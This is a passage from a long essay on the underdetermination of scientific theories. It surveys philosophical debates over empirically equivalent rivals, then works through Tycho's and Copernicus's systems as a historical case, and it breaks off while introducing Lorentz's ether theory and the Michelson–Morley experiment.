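Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, agrees that two empirically equivalent and scientifically respectable systems of the world would pose a serious problem, but argues that nobody could know they had found such a pair. Even if a theory is meant to cover everything, someone may later detect a kind of phenomenon it leaves out, and that phenomenon might favor one system over the other. Acuña considers the possibility of such a pair, like Descartes's demon, an interesting puzzle about knowledge with no particular bearing on science.

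Okasha objects to total theories on the grounds that we may not be able to say what their observable consequences are, an objection Acuña also reports. The same term can describe an observation in one theory and an unobserved cause in another, so the line between observation and theory depends on context. A total theory covers everything, so it has no wider context that could fix the line.

Two equivalent systems of the world could exist without anyone recognizing them, so Acuña's argument does not show that they are impossible. But the equivalence premise is a positive claim, and its defenders have to give some reason to believe it. No one has written down even one complete system of the world, let alone two that agree on every observation.

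### Earman's defence and Kitcher's demand

The philosopher of physics John Earman thought Laudan and Leplin had dismissed the problem too easily. In a 1993 paper summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that nobody can say how serious underdetermination is without specifying a method for learning from evidence. Using a Bayesian method, he showed that hypotheses about unobservable things face a difficulty that does not affect hypotheses about things that are observable but have not been observed.

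The problem of empirically equivalent rivals goes beyond general scepticism about induction, as the sealed music box shows. The owner hasn't yet observed whether it will play on its thousandth winding, but can find out by winding it. An owner who starts with a poor estimate of how often it jams can correct that estimate with more windings. But if windings are the only evidence, the owner can never learn whether the box contains a spring or a magnet. The result of each winding is equally probable on both hypotheses, so someone who starts with even odds will still have even odds after a million windings. They could trust induction completely when predicting jams and still be unable to tell which mechanism is inside.

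Earman's argument shows what happens to a learner who faces a pair of equivalent hypotheses, but not how common serious pairs are. He gave two examples from physics. The first pairs Newton's theory of gravity with a version that replaces the gravitational force with curvature in spacetime and predicts the same orbits. John Norton has argued that theories we can prove equivalent are probably one theory in two wordings. The second example comes from general relativity, which allows universes whose overall shapes differ in ways no observer could detect, even one who lived forever, because light from the parts that would reveal the difference never reaches the observer.

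Earman suggested that "only a lack of imagination" may keep us from seeing similar cases everywhere, though he admitted that his examples did not show how widespread the problem is. Most philosophers of science were not persuaded. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, where it is unclear what a serious alternative would look like, so they are poor evidence about biology or geology. In 1993 Philip Kitcher asked those who raise the problem to "give us a rival explanation", so that we can then consider whether it is serious enough to shake our confidence.

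If Earman is right about imagination, it is unfair to demand that someone produce a rival. Failing to produce one is good evidence that none exists only if people would probably have thought of a rival that did exist. No physicist in 1850 could have produced general relativity if asked for a rival to Newton's theory of gravity. In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford accepts that the few convincing examples of empirically equivalent theories don't support a claim about all theories. But he argues that rivals nobody has thought of yet threaten our theories just as much, even if they are not empirically equivalent.

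Kitcher's side can answer that if the mere possibility of a rival were enough reason to suspend belief, we would have to suspend everyday beliefs as well as scientific ones. Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science*, surveyed the general arguments for underdetermination and similarly found that they establish either nothing of great significance or a familiar kind of scepticism. Kitcher's demand is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe about a particular theory today, but it is much less useful for estimating how many rivals exist, because it leaves out the ones we have not imagined.

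### What constructive empiricism claims

Van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism*, the best-known form of anti-realism, does not depend on every theory having an empirically equivalent rival, though many readers assume it does. On this view, science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true. A scientist who accepts a theory must believe it is empirically adequate, but need not believe its claims about unobservable things. Van Fraassen used the drifting Newtonian universe to illustrate the difference. If the version at rest is empirically adequate, so are all the drifting ones, and a constructive empiricist can leave the question of absolute velocity open.

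Equivalent rivals, however many there are, therefore do not threaten the constructive empiricist's beliefs. Van Fraassen stops at empirical adequacy because he thinks it is the least we can believe while still making full use of our theories.

Critics object that believing a theory empirically adequate also goes far beyond the evidence, since empirical adequacy covers observations nobody has made yet. Theories that fit all the data so far can still make different predictions. Critics argue that if the possibility of rivals is a reason not to believe in electrons, it should also be a reason not to trust a theory's predictions. Van Fraassen accepts that believing a theory empirically adequate is risky, but he points out that believing it true is riskier, and he denies that it is rational to take the larger risk just because one has already taken the smaller.

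This reply shows that a constructive empiricist can consistently trust a theory's predictions without believing in its unobservable causes, but not that everyone else should withhold that belief. Most philosophers of science see no reason to believe as little as they can when the evidence may justify believing more.

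## Rival theories produced by a recipe

Kitcher would not doubt a theory until someone showed him a rival. A recipe that produced an empirically equivalent rival to any theory would meet his demand in every case. Kukla argued that nothing less than such a recipe could prove the premise that every theory has empirically equivalent rivals. Tulodziecki points out that scientists can hardly produce serious alternatives on demand.

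The kinetic theory of gases is a convenient test case. According to this theory, a gas consists of molecules that are too small to see and always moving, and its pressure comes from their collisions with the container's walls. If N molecules of mass m occupy a volume V, the pressure is Nm⟨v²⟩/3V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of their squared speeds. That average depends only on the temperature, so halving the volume at a constant temperature doubles the pressure, which anyone can check with a piston and a gauge.

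### Kukla's recipes

The simplest recipe, which van Fraassen described in 1984, is to keep all of a theory's observable predictions and deny the theory. Applied to the kinetic theory of gases, it produces the claim that pistons, gauges and thermometers behave exactly as the theory predicts, but the theory is false.

Kukla also suggested that the world might obey one theory when someone observes it and another the rest of the time. A gas might consist of molecules while someone watches the gauge and become a continuous substance when nobody does. The change could not leave any trace, so if a pen recorder tracked the pressure overnight, the chart would have to look as though molecules had been hitting the walls all night.

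Powerful beings might instead be manipulating our experience so that the kinetic theory merely appears true. In one of Kukla's versions, which Tulodziecki describes, the beings build an exact copy of our universe, including unobservable things such as molecules. The copy differs from the universe of ordinary physics only in needing a machine, which the beings occasionally turn off for maintenance.

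Critics call such rivals *parasitic*, because nobody can state them without referring to the theory they copy. To work out what the jelly hypothesis predicts for a compressed gas, a physicist has to use the kinetic theory. Critics also say no scientist would take these rivals seriously. Kukla replied that this describes how scientists behave but gives no reason to think the rivals are false.

Kukla is right about that, but parasitism also affects what the evidence supports. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003), Norton compares these rivals to the claim that God created the Earth in 4004 BC, complete with fossils. The fossils fit this claim, but they don't favor 4004 BC over 8008 BC or last Tuesday. In the same way, no gauge reading is evidence that an unwatched gas turns into jelly rather than foam. Norton calls the denial of a theory's unobservable claims a "gratuitous impoverishment",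 because it discards the claims that generate the theory's predictions and gain support when those predictions succeed.

Norton concludes that the evidence confirms the kinetic theory more strongly than it confirms the denial of its claims. Bayes's rule supports this conclusion, with a complication. Suppose that before any experiments a physicist gives the kinetic theory a probability of 0.2. She also thinks that if the theory is false, there is a one-in-ten chance that gases will behave as it predicts anyway. The rival "gases behave as predicted, but the theory is false" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If she learns that gases do behave as predicted, only these two possibilities remain. The kinetic theory's probability rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and the rival's rises to 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29.

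The evidence counts heavily against the rival's claim that the kinetic theory is false, lowering the probability of that claim from 0.8 to 0.29. But the probability of the rival as a whole has risen from 0.08 to 0.29, only because the rival includes the successful predictions. The odds are still five to two in favor of the kinetic theory, so Kukla can still say that the evidence did not change them. Most people would dismiss the nocturnal jelly because they give it a very low prior.

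The bare denial is also much less specific than the jelly hypothesis. It would be true if any other theory with the same predictions were true, including one nobody has thought of, so it doesn't describe a particular rival.

### Craig's theorem

In 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that seems to let us keep a theory's predictions without the theory. It applies to any theory precise enough for a computer to list its theorems. We divide the theory's vocabulary into observational words, such as "gauge", and theoretical words, such as "molecule". The computer then deletes every theorem that contains a theoretical word, which leaves the theory's observable consequences.

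We may have no way to tell whether a particular sentence belongs to this list, so the list is not yet a usable set of axioms. A sentence that hasn't appeared after a million steps might still appear later. Craig solved this by replacing the nth sentence on the list with n copies of itself, joined by "and". If the third sentence is "halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure", the third axiom is that sentence repeated three times. To check whether a string of copies is an axiom, we count the copies, run the computer until the list has that many sentences, and see whether the last one matches. The new axioms never mention molecules, but they have exactly the same observable consequences as the kinetic theory.

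Craig's axioms don't compete with the kinetic theory, though, because the kinetic theory entails every one of them. Anyone who believes it already believes them. They also don't offer another explanation of why the pressure doubles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats Craig's construction as a change of subject, since we already knew that someone could believe only a theory's observable consequences. Adding "and the kinetic theory is false" to Craig's axioms would make the two contradict each other, but that repeats van Fraassen's recipe.

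Craig's theorem can also be used to argue against underdetermination. If scientists could write down everything observable without using a theory, they could accept that description and avoid choosing between theories. Quine discussed this challenge in 1975, and *Craig's Theorem and the Empirical Underdetermination Thesis Reassessed* (1999) argues that he conceded too much to it. The challenge works only if a mechanical procedure could list every relevant true statement of the form "under these conditions, this will be observed", and Quine seems to have overlooked this requirement. A theory with explicit axioms provides a procedure for listing its own predictions, but there may be no procedure for listing all the true statements of this form.

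Physicists would also have lost something by giving up molecules. Thermodynamics relates heat, pressure and temperature without mentioning molecules, and finding an observation that would distinguish it from the kinetic theory once seemed hopeless. According to the kinetic theory, water in a kettle on a fire could freeze, but the chance is so small that nobody will ever see it happen. Norton notes that physicists found observations that could distinguish the two theories once they stopped thinking about such intractable cases. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid, supported the existence of atoms through the more general theory of statistical mechanics. Someone who had kept only the known gas laws would have had no reason to expect the jittering.

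### Adding a claim that makes no difference

Van Fraassen produced his drifting universes by adding to Newton's laws rather than denying them. He postulated that the solar system's centre of gravity has a constant absolute velocity v. Each value of v gives a different theory, but they all make the same predictions.

We can verify this by giving every body in the universe the same extra constant velocity v, so that a body that would have been at position x at time t is instead at x + vt. The distances between bodies do not change, so neither do the gravitational forces. The accelerations also stay the same, because v is constant, so Newton's laws still hold. The molecules in a gas hit the walls of their container just as hard as before, because the walls are drifting too.

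Anyone can produce more rivals like this. A London School of Economics text takes an arbitrary successful theory and adds the claim that an undetectable beetle is flying around. Adding instead the claim that there is no such beetle gives a second theory, which contradicts the first and is just as successful. Earman called such examples "Kuklaisms".

Acuña thinks van Fraassen's example reveals a flaw in how Newton formulated his theory, rather than a choice between competing theories. Physicists argued about whether absolute velocity meant anything, as Leibniz did with Newton's ally Samuel Clarke, but never about which value of v was correct.

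Newton could not have dropped absolute velocity, however. Acceleration has visible effects, as when water climbs the sides of a spinning bucket, and Newton thought he needed absolute space to explain them. If absolute space exists, every body has a velocity relative to it.

The solution was neo-Newtonian spacetime, which keeps absolute acceleration but has no absolute velocity. Suppose a train takes ten seconds to go from rest to 20 metres per second, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the universe is drifting in the same direction at 100 metres per second, the train goes from 100 to 120, and its acceleration is the same. Acceleration depends only on the change in velocity, so we can define it without knowing how fast the universe is drifting. In neo-Newtonian spacetime, there is no fact about whether a point in space today is the same point as one yesterday, so it makes no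 sense to ask how fast the whole universe is moving.

### Stanford's dilemma

In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford argues that recipes for equivalent theories merely replace underdetermination with familiar philosophical puzzles. He thinks Kukla's recipes, which work on every theory, only repeat the problem of Descartes's demon. A recipe tailored to one theory, like van Fraassen's, avoids this by adding a claim that the theory itself implies we could never test, such as Newton's theory plus the claim that the universe is at rest. The sensible response is to leave that claim out. A Newtonian who wrongly believed it would still be right about nearly everything else.

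A defender of recipes can object that denying the kinetic theory is much less drastic than positing a demon, since it doesn't cast doubt on tables and chairs. But a similar recipe produces the theory that dinosaurs never lived, though every bone and footprint is just as it would be if they had. Someone who doubts molecules because of such a recipe needs a further reason not to doubt dinosaurs. A constructive empiricist can reply that anyone alive at the time could have seen a dinosaur, but that reply depends on a view about why observability matters, which the recipe does not support.

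His advice to cut untestable claims is harder to apply than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that there is no general guarantee that we can find a formulation that keeps what the rivals share and removes the rest. Newton published his theory in 1687, and the work that led to neo-Newtonian spacetime began only in 1909. Until that work was done, a Newtonian could decline to guess the universe's velocity but had no worked-out theory that left it out. The encyclopedia adds that even a successful reformulation doesn't show that the old versions were the same theory unless we make strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning.

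According to Tulodziecki, a recipe that guarantees a rival to every theory poses no threat specific to science. An argument that relies on the details of one scientific theory may create a real problem for that theory, but it does not guarantee rivals to others.

### Norton's argument from easy proofs

Two theories can look like rivals only because they use different words. In *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* (2003), Magnus imagines a version of atomic physics that swaps the words "electron" and "proton" everywhere. Its supporters say that "electrons" are positively charged and sit at the centre of the atom. We could translate their theory into ours by swapping the words back, so the two are probably the same theory.

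Norton suspects that something similar is true of most of the examples that philosophers take from physics. A theory usually has far too many observable consequences to list. To prove that another theory has the same ones, we need a compact description of them, and normally only the theory's own unobservable structure provides that. A short proof therefore has to match the structure of one theory with the structure of the other. If everything matches, we can translate each theory into the other. If one has a part with no counterpart in the other, that part isn't needed for the predictions, and it may not represent anything physical. Norton concludes that theories we can prove observationally equivalent in a journal article are strong candidates for being variants of one theory.

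He exempts rivals like Kukla's, which obviously differ from the original theory on whether molecules exist. Their equivalence to the original is easy to prove because they make the same predictions by definition.

Henri Poincaré's imaginary flat world shows how hard it can be to apply this argument. Its inhabitants live on a disc of radius R that gets colder toward the edge, with the temperature at distance r from the centre proportional to R² − r². The length of everything on the disc is proportional to its temperature, so a measuring rod halfway to the edge is three-quarters as long as it was at the centre. The inhabitants shrink too, so they don't notice. However many rods they lay end to end, they never reach the edge, so they conclude that their world is infinite. If they measure a circle halfway out with very short rods, its circumference is about 7.6 times its radius, instead of the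 usual 6.28. They could explain this by saying that their space is not Euclidean, or that it is Euclidean and everything in it shrinks toward the edge.

Hans Reichenbach generalized the example, arguing that physicists can keep almost any geometry if they posit a "universal force" that distorts all measuring instruments alike. He regarded the resulting theories as descriptions of the same facts, like a person's height in metres and in feet. Quine made a similar claim about an infinite universe and a finite one in which things shrink as they move away from the centre. Magnus replies that only the finite universe has a unique centre, so it is unclear how to translate "this point is the centre" into the theory of the infinite one.

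Acuña thinks the example is harmless even if the theories really are rivals. Ordinary forces have sources, such as masses or electric charges, and observable effects that give us evidence for them. We have no such evidence for a universal force, so the theory without it is better supported. Acuña allows that some future theory might connect universal forces with something observable, which would be a reason to take them seriously.

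Early quantum mechanics provides the strongest evidence against trusting short proofs of equivalence. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger and Carl Eckart independently published arguments that Schrödinger's wave mechanics was equivalent to Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics. Physicists came to treat them as two versions of one theory, and Norton uses them as an example of theories that translate into each other without loss. But Magnus reports that F. A. Muller re-examined the case in 1997 and found that the theories were not equivalent in 1926. At the time, Schrödinger thought of an electron as a spread-out wave of charged matter, so a small detector should pick up only the part of the electron's charge that lies inside it. Matrix mechanics had no straightforward way to represent positions in space and did not make this prediction.

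So the two theories, which most people considered a textbook case of equivalence, differed in a way that an experiment might have tested. Treating them as one theory still proved useful, and within a decade John von Neumann had developed a single mathematical framework for their successors. But the episode shows that physicists can mistake two theories for one, as well as one for two. Bradley, another critic of Norton, offers Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity as a counterexample.

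Frost-Arnold and Magnus would keep a seemingly superfluous part of a theory if scientists have reason to expect to detect it someday, as they did with neutrinos before the first detectors, or if it helps them develop the theory. Absolute velocity now fails both tests, but in Newton's time it would have passed the second, since he couldn't see how to do mechanics without it.

Norton's argument also covers only theories whose equivalence we can prove. Two theories with very different structures might make all the same predictions even if nobody can prove it. His argument undermines the use of known examples as evidence that every theory has a rival, but it leaves open how many unknown rivals exist.

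### What makes a rival serious

Recipes show that empirically equivalent rivals exist and take almost no effort to produce, but not that the evidence supports those rivals as well as it supports the originals. A constructed rival deserves more attention if scientists can state it without mentioning the original theory, if it explains the observations in its own way, and if it gives them something to investigate.

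Newton described a model of gases that meets these conditions. In it, neighbouring particles push each other away with a force of k/d, where d is the distance between them and k is a constant. Each particle at the wall pushes on an area of about d², so the pressure is about k/d³. Each particle also takes up a volume of about d³, so the pressure is inversely proportional to the volume of the gas. The kinetic theory gives the same relation, but in Newton's model the particles do not have to move.

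This model explains pressure by repulsion instead of collisions, and a physicist could state it without having heard of the kinetic theory. It also raises questions to investigate, such as what causes the repulsion and why it gets stronger when the gas is heated. A recipe can sometimes produce rivals that are not parasitic, such as computer-generated models of cosmic inflation (the very rapid expansion of the early universe).

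But a rival theory with its own explanation is not guaranteed to make all the same predictions. For example, moving molecules would make a grain of dust in the gas jitter, but a theory in which the particles stay still gives no reason to expect this. Kukla's denial of the kinetic theory avoids this risk because it takes all its predictions from that theory, including the jittering.

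## Tycho's astronomy against Copernicus's

Seventeenth-century astronomers had to choose between two rival theories, neither of which came from a recipe for generating rivals. Nicolaus Copernicus published the first in 1543, proposing that the Earth spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the best observer of his time, published the second in 1588. In his theory, the Sun, Moon and stars circle a stationary Earth, while Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun. Tycho admired Copernicus's mathematics but thought the Earth a "hulking, lazy body, unfit for motion" (quoted in Graney 2011, *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*).

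### Where the two systems agree

Suppose we measure positions from the Sun. At some moment, let **e** be the Earth's position, **p** a planet's, and **m** the Moon's position relative to the Earth. Subtracting **e** from the position of every body in Copernicus's system gives Tycho's system.

| Body | Copernicus | Tycho |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | −**e** |
| Earth | **e** | 0 |
| Planet | **p** | **p** − **e** |
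| Moon | **e** + **m** | **m** |

The Earth is now at rest and the Sun circles it. The planet's new position is the Sun's new position plus the same **p** as before, so the planet still circles the Sun. For any two planets at **p** and **q**, **e** cancels in the difference between their new positions: (**p** − **e**) − (**q** − **e**) = **p** − **q**. So every distance and direction within the solar system stays the same. If the Earth is 1 unit east of the Sun and Mars is 1.5 units north of the Sun, then Mars is about 1.8 units northwest of the Earth in both systems.

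Galileo's most famous evidence against Ptolemy's system, which astronomers had used since the second century, did not count against Tycho's. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stayed between the Earth and the Sun, so nobody on Earth should ever see its sunlit side in full. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, so it must pass behind the Sun. But the phase we see depends only on the relative positions of the Sun, Venus and the Earth, which are the same in Tycho's system as in Copernicus's. Only observations of the stars could distinguish the two systems, as Graney (2009) argues in *How Marius Was Right and Galileo Was Wrong*.

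### The size of the stars

Tycho did not apply the subtraction to the stars, which he placed just beyond Saturn. If Copernicus was right, the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other in six months, and the stars should appear to shift as it does, an effect called *annual parallax*. Tycho could measure a star's position to within about an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), and he found no shift. Copernicus had already explained that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible.

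Tycho worked out what that explanation implied in a 1589 letter to Christoph Rothmann, a German Copernican. The Vatican Observatory's *Was Tycho Brahe Inspired by St Augustine* gives the letter in translation. An object that looks one arcminute wide is about 3,438 times as far away as it is wide. The Earth's orbit is two Earth–Sun distances across, so for it to look no wider than an arcminute from a star, the star must be at least 2 × 3,438, or nearly 7,000, Earth–Sun distances away, which is more than 700 times as far as Saturn.

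But many stars seemed to have a visible width. Tycho estimated that stars of middling brightness were one arcminute wide and the brightest two or almost three. At 7,000 Earth–Sun distances, a star that looks one arcminute wide would have to be as wide as the Earth's orbit, or some 220 times as wide as the Sun. If the stars lay just beyond Saturn, a typical bright one would be about 80 percent as wide as the Sun, according to Graney (2011), in *Regarding How Tycho Brahe Noted the Absurdity of the Copernican Theory*.

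Moving the stars farther away made the problem worse. A star's width divided by the width of the Earth's orbit equals the angle the star fills in our sky divided by the angle the orbit would fill seen from the star. If the first angle is large enough to see and the second is too small to detect, the star must be wider than the orbit.

Rothmann asked what was absurd about a star that size. He wrote that the greater the king, the larger the palace he should have, and God is infinite. Tycho replied that nature shows proportion among its parts, and that such stars would have none. Graney describes Rothmann's answer as an appeal to God to rescue a troubled theory. Vanin (2026), in *The Tychonic System*, reads it as the more ordinary point that nothing known at the time prevented stars from being that big. Vanin's reading is fair, but it does not refute Tycho's calculation. *Galileo between Jesuits*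 (2021) quotes the historian Albert Van Helden, who called Tycho's logic "impeccable" and his measurements "above reproach".

### The telescope and Riccioli's verdict

Through early telescopes, bright stars looked like small round discs a few arcseconds wide (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute). In 1614 the German astronomer Simon Marius cited these discs as evidence for Tycho. Galileo argued in 1624 that the stars need not be enormous, because the discs were much smaller than Tycho's figures. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) rejects this argument on the grounds that the telescope also made astronomers more sensitive to parallax, by a similar factor. Since they still detected none, the stars had to be farther away, which roughly cancelled the reduction in their calculated size.

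Vanin disagrees about the second part. He points out that astronomers had no good way to measure small angles with a telescope until the 1660s, so for decades they could hardly improve on Tycho's limit of one arcminute. The astronomer Martinus Hortensius had measured discs of 2 to 10 arcseconds. Combined with Tycho's limit, his measurements imply stars between 7 and 37 times as wide as the Sun, which is large but hardly absurd. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured the disc of Sirius, the brightest star, at 18 arcseconds, and believed that a telescope would reveal a total shift of 20 arcseconds. On those figures, Sirius would be at least nine-tenths as wide as the Earth's orbit. So the strength of the argument depended partly on how small a shift astronomers would have noticed.

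Riccioli's *Almagestum Novum* of 1651 gave the fullest contemporary assessment of the dispute, setting out 126 arguments, 49 for the Earth's motion and 77 against, with the replies to each. He decided against Copernicus because of a few objections that he thought Copernicans could not answer, above all the one based on the size of the stars. He thought that most of the arguments on both sides had good answers, and he dismissed some on each side as silly. Religious arguments played a small part. Later writers mocked him for deciding by a count of arguments, which Graney shows he did not do.

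Another argument concerned the Earth's rotation. Galileo had argued that we can't feel the Earth's motion for the same reason that passengers below deck can't feel a ship sailing smoothly. Riccioli saw that this comparison fails for a spinning Earth. The ground moves eastward faster near the equator than near the poles, so a cannonball fired north should drift east of its target. A ball dropped from a tower should also land slightly east, because the top of the tower moves faster than the bottom. Riccioli thought skilled gunners would have noticed the cannonball's drift.

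These effects are real but far too small for anyone to have noticed by accident. A ball dropped 30 yards in London lands about two millimetres to the east. Isaac Newton proposed this experiment to Robert Hooke in 1679, and Hooke tried it without success.

Riccioli concluded that a system like Tycho's was the "least absurd" available. In his own version, Jupiter and Saturn circled the Earth instead of the Sun. It is hard to know how far he believed this conclusion, because the Catholic Church had forbidden its members to defend Copernicus's theory as true. Vanin argues that hardly anyone who was free to choose adopted Tycho's system, and that many Jesuits who taught it privately preferred Copernicus's. If Vanin is right, we have reason not to treat the system's popularity as evidence of its merits, but that doesn't answer Riccioli's objections to Copernicus's theory.

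The main objection failed because the discs were not the bodies of stars. Graney's *The Telescope Speaks for Tycho* explains that light spreads out as it passes through a telescope's round opening, so a single point of light produces a small disc. The outer part of the disc is too faint to see when the star is dim, so bright stars look wider. The discs that people saw with the naked eye were also illusions. A false auxiliary hypothesis, that a star's apparent width is its real width, had made the evidence seem to favour the theory that eventually lost.

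Astronomers found a way to test that auxiliary hypothesis without assuming that either system was right. In 1637 Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades, a cluster of stars. The Moon moves across the sky by about half an arcsecond per second, so it should have taken about ten seconds to cover a disc five arcseconds wide, but the stars vanished all at once. His observations appeared in print only after Riccioli's book. By the early eighteenth century, some astronomers had accepted that the apparent size of stars was, in Edmond Halley's words, an "Optick Fallacy".

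### What ended the tie

Removing the objection about stars left open whether the Earth moves. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, published in 1687, gave astronomers a strong reason to think it does. The Earth's path is curved, unlike the steady drift of van Fraassen's Newtonian universes, so treating the Earth as fixed gives every other body an extra acceleration. Under Newton's laws, that acceleration requires a force. A follower of Tycho would have had to suppose that a force with no known source pushes the Sun and all the planets around together once a year. Newton's theory needs no such force if the Earth orbits the Sun. The Sun is about 330,000 times as massive as the Earth, so their mutual attraction keeps the Earth in orbit but barely moves the Sun.

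Astronomers found the first direct evidence from the stars for Copernicus's theory while looking for something else. In the 1720s James Bradley and Samuel Molyneux tried to measure the parallax of the star Gamma Draconis, which would have confirmed the theory. The star did move over the year, but not in the way parallax would cause. According to the historian Whewell, Bradley first suspected that the Earth's axis was wobbling, but ruled this out by observing a star on the other side of the pole. He and Molyneux also rejected the explanation that the atmosphere changed shape over the year.

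Bradley eventually realized that the cause was the Earth's speed. Someone running through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward, and an astronomer on a moving Earth has to tilt a telescope slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion. The angle depends on the ratio of the Earth's speed to the speed of light. According to Perth Observatory's *Further refining the measurement of the speed of light*, Bradley calculated that light takes 8 minutes and 12 seconds to travel from the Sun to the Earth. In a year the Earth travels about 6.28 (2π) times that distance. Light is therefore about 10,200 times as fast as the Earth, which gives a tilt of about 20 arcseconds.

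This effect, the *aberration of starlight*, is easy to distinguish from parallax. It depends on the Earth's velocity rather than its position, so it is three months out of phase with parallax, and it is equally large for near and distant stars. Bradley described it in *Letter, from James Bradley to Edmond Halley*, which the Royal Society heard in January 1729.

Bradley still found no parallax, although he would have noticed one larger than an arcsecond. The Flamsteed Astronomy Society notes that this put Gamma Draconis at least 400,000 Earth–Sun distances away, nearly sixty times Tycho's minimum. Measuring a smaller shift took another century, partly because it required observations throughout the year, and seasonal temperature changes affected the instruments. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel announced a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni. Parallax is by convention half the total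 shift, so his figure put the star about 657,000 Earth–Sun distances away. The modern value for the parallax is 0.286 arcseconds, according to UNLV's *Friedrich Bessel*.

### Whether the early Copernicans had good reasons

Johannes Kepler and Galileo had sided with Copernicus by 1600, before any of this evidence existed. In *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), Duhem argued that logic was on the side of their opponents, Andreas Osiander and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine. Osiander had added an unsigned preface to Copernicus's book saying that its hypotheses need not be true, and Bellarmine had objected to Galileo's treating them as established. Both systems accounted for the known facts, so Duhem thought astronomers were entitled to use Copernicus's theory for calculation but not to declare it true. Many later historians and philosophers have agreed that the early Copernicans were right mostly by luck.

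Crupi (2023) disputes this in *The case of early Copernicanism*, updating a 1975 argument by the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar. Lakatos and Zahar held that facts already known in Copernicus's time supported his theory more than Ptolemy's, because his theory led to them naturally while Ptolemy's had to be adjusted to fit.

Crupi makes this standard more exact: a fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory's core claims together with an independent observation, but not from the core claims alone. For example, Mars is sometimes at a right angle to the Sun in our sky. If the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, that observation implies that Mars's orbit lies outside the Earth's, so Mars will seem to move backwards when it is opposite the Sun, because the Earth is then overtaking it. Astronomers had long known that it does. Ptolemy's core claim that Mars circles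 the Earth on a combination of circles does not imply this, so he had to adjust the circles to fit. Crupi lists nine facts of this kind, all known well before Copernicus.

He thinks Kepler had much the same idea. The astronomer Christopher Clavius had said in 1581 that Copernicus's success proved little, since a clever person can always derive true conclusions from false premises. In 1596 Kepler rejected that kind of argument, partly because Copernicus's theory let him infer one observed fact from another.

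The nine facts are a good reason to prefer Copernicus to Ptolemy, but not obviously a reason to prefer him to Tycho. Crupi counts Tycho's system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's, since both give each planet the same path around the Earth, and he tests only the core claims that the two share. If we take Tycho's core claims to be that the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, they imply the same backward motion for Mars as Copernicus's do. They also imply the other eight facts, because all nine concern relative positions in the solar system, which the subtraction leaves unchanged. Crupi considers this difference in classification merely verbal, but his result depends on it.

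Kepler had other reasons that did bear on the Earth's motion. Venus takes 225 days to circle the Sun and Mars takes 687, so the Earth's 365 days fit between them if the Earth is a planet. In 1619 he published a more precise regularity, now called his third law. Among bodies circling the same centre, the square of the time each takes to complete an orbit is proportional to the cube of its distance from that centre. The Earth fits this law if it circles the Sun. In Tycho's system, the Sun and Moon both circle the Earth. The Sun takes about 13 times as long as the Moon and, on Tycho's figures, is about 19 times as far away. The square of the first ratio is about 180 and the cube of the second is about 7,000, but the law requires them to be equal. Vanin considers this strong evidence against Tycho. A follower of Tycho could say that the law holds only for bodies circling the Sun, but this became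 harder to maintain once astronomers found that Jupiter's moons obey it too.

So an astronomer in 1600 could reasonably have preferred either system, and Duhem was right that neither had been proved. By the 1620s the case for the Earth's motion from the planets was stronger than he allowed, although the objection about the stars still had no good answer.

Crupi also raises a difficulty for his own view. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when astronomers already knew all nine facts. If those facts supported it so strongly, Greek astronomers should have accepted it, and most historians believe they did not. Crupi prefers the solution of the historian Lucio Russo, who argues that later Greek astronomers did adopt and develop the idea, in works that are now lost. Crupi acknowledges that this is far from the mainstream view.

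### How far the equivalence went

Tycho's and Copernicus's systems were tied only on positions within the solar system. The tie ended when astronomers connected the systems to a theory of forces and to observations of the stars, which is how Laudan and Leplin expected such ties to end. But 141 years passed between Tycho's book and Bradley's letter, and for much of that time a competent astronomer could think the evidence favoured the wrong system.

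A follower of Tycho could have restored the tie by subtracting the Earth's position from the stars as well. Every star, and all the starlight already on its way to us, would then trace a yearly loop the size of the Earth's orbit, in step with the Sun. This would reproduce both parallax and aberration. But it would also turn a theory that astronomers had taken seriously into another rival produced by a recipe, in which the whole universe shares the motion of one planet for no known reason. A single case can't show how often serious rivals stay tied for this long. The next pair of theories agreed about much more than the positions of the planets.

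## Lorentz's ether theory against special relativity

Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in the *ether*, an invisible medium filling all of space, much as sound is a wave in air. The Earth circles the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so they expected it to be moving through the ether. The American physicist Albert Michelson looked for signs of this motion in 1881, and again with Edward Morley in 1887, and found none. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz developed a theory that kept the ether and explained why nobody could detect it. Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, has no ether. In their finished forms, the two theories predict the same result for every experiment on light, electricity and moving bodies in which gravity plays no part.

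### The Michelson–Morley experiment

Michelson and Morley split a beam of light in two, sent the halves back and forth along two perpendicular arms, and recombined them. The overlapping beams produced bright and dark bands called fringes, which would shift if one beam fell behind the other. They reflected each beam several times to give each arm an effective length L of about 11 metres.

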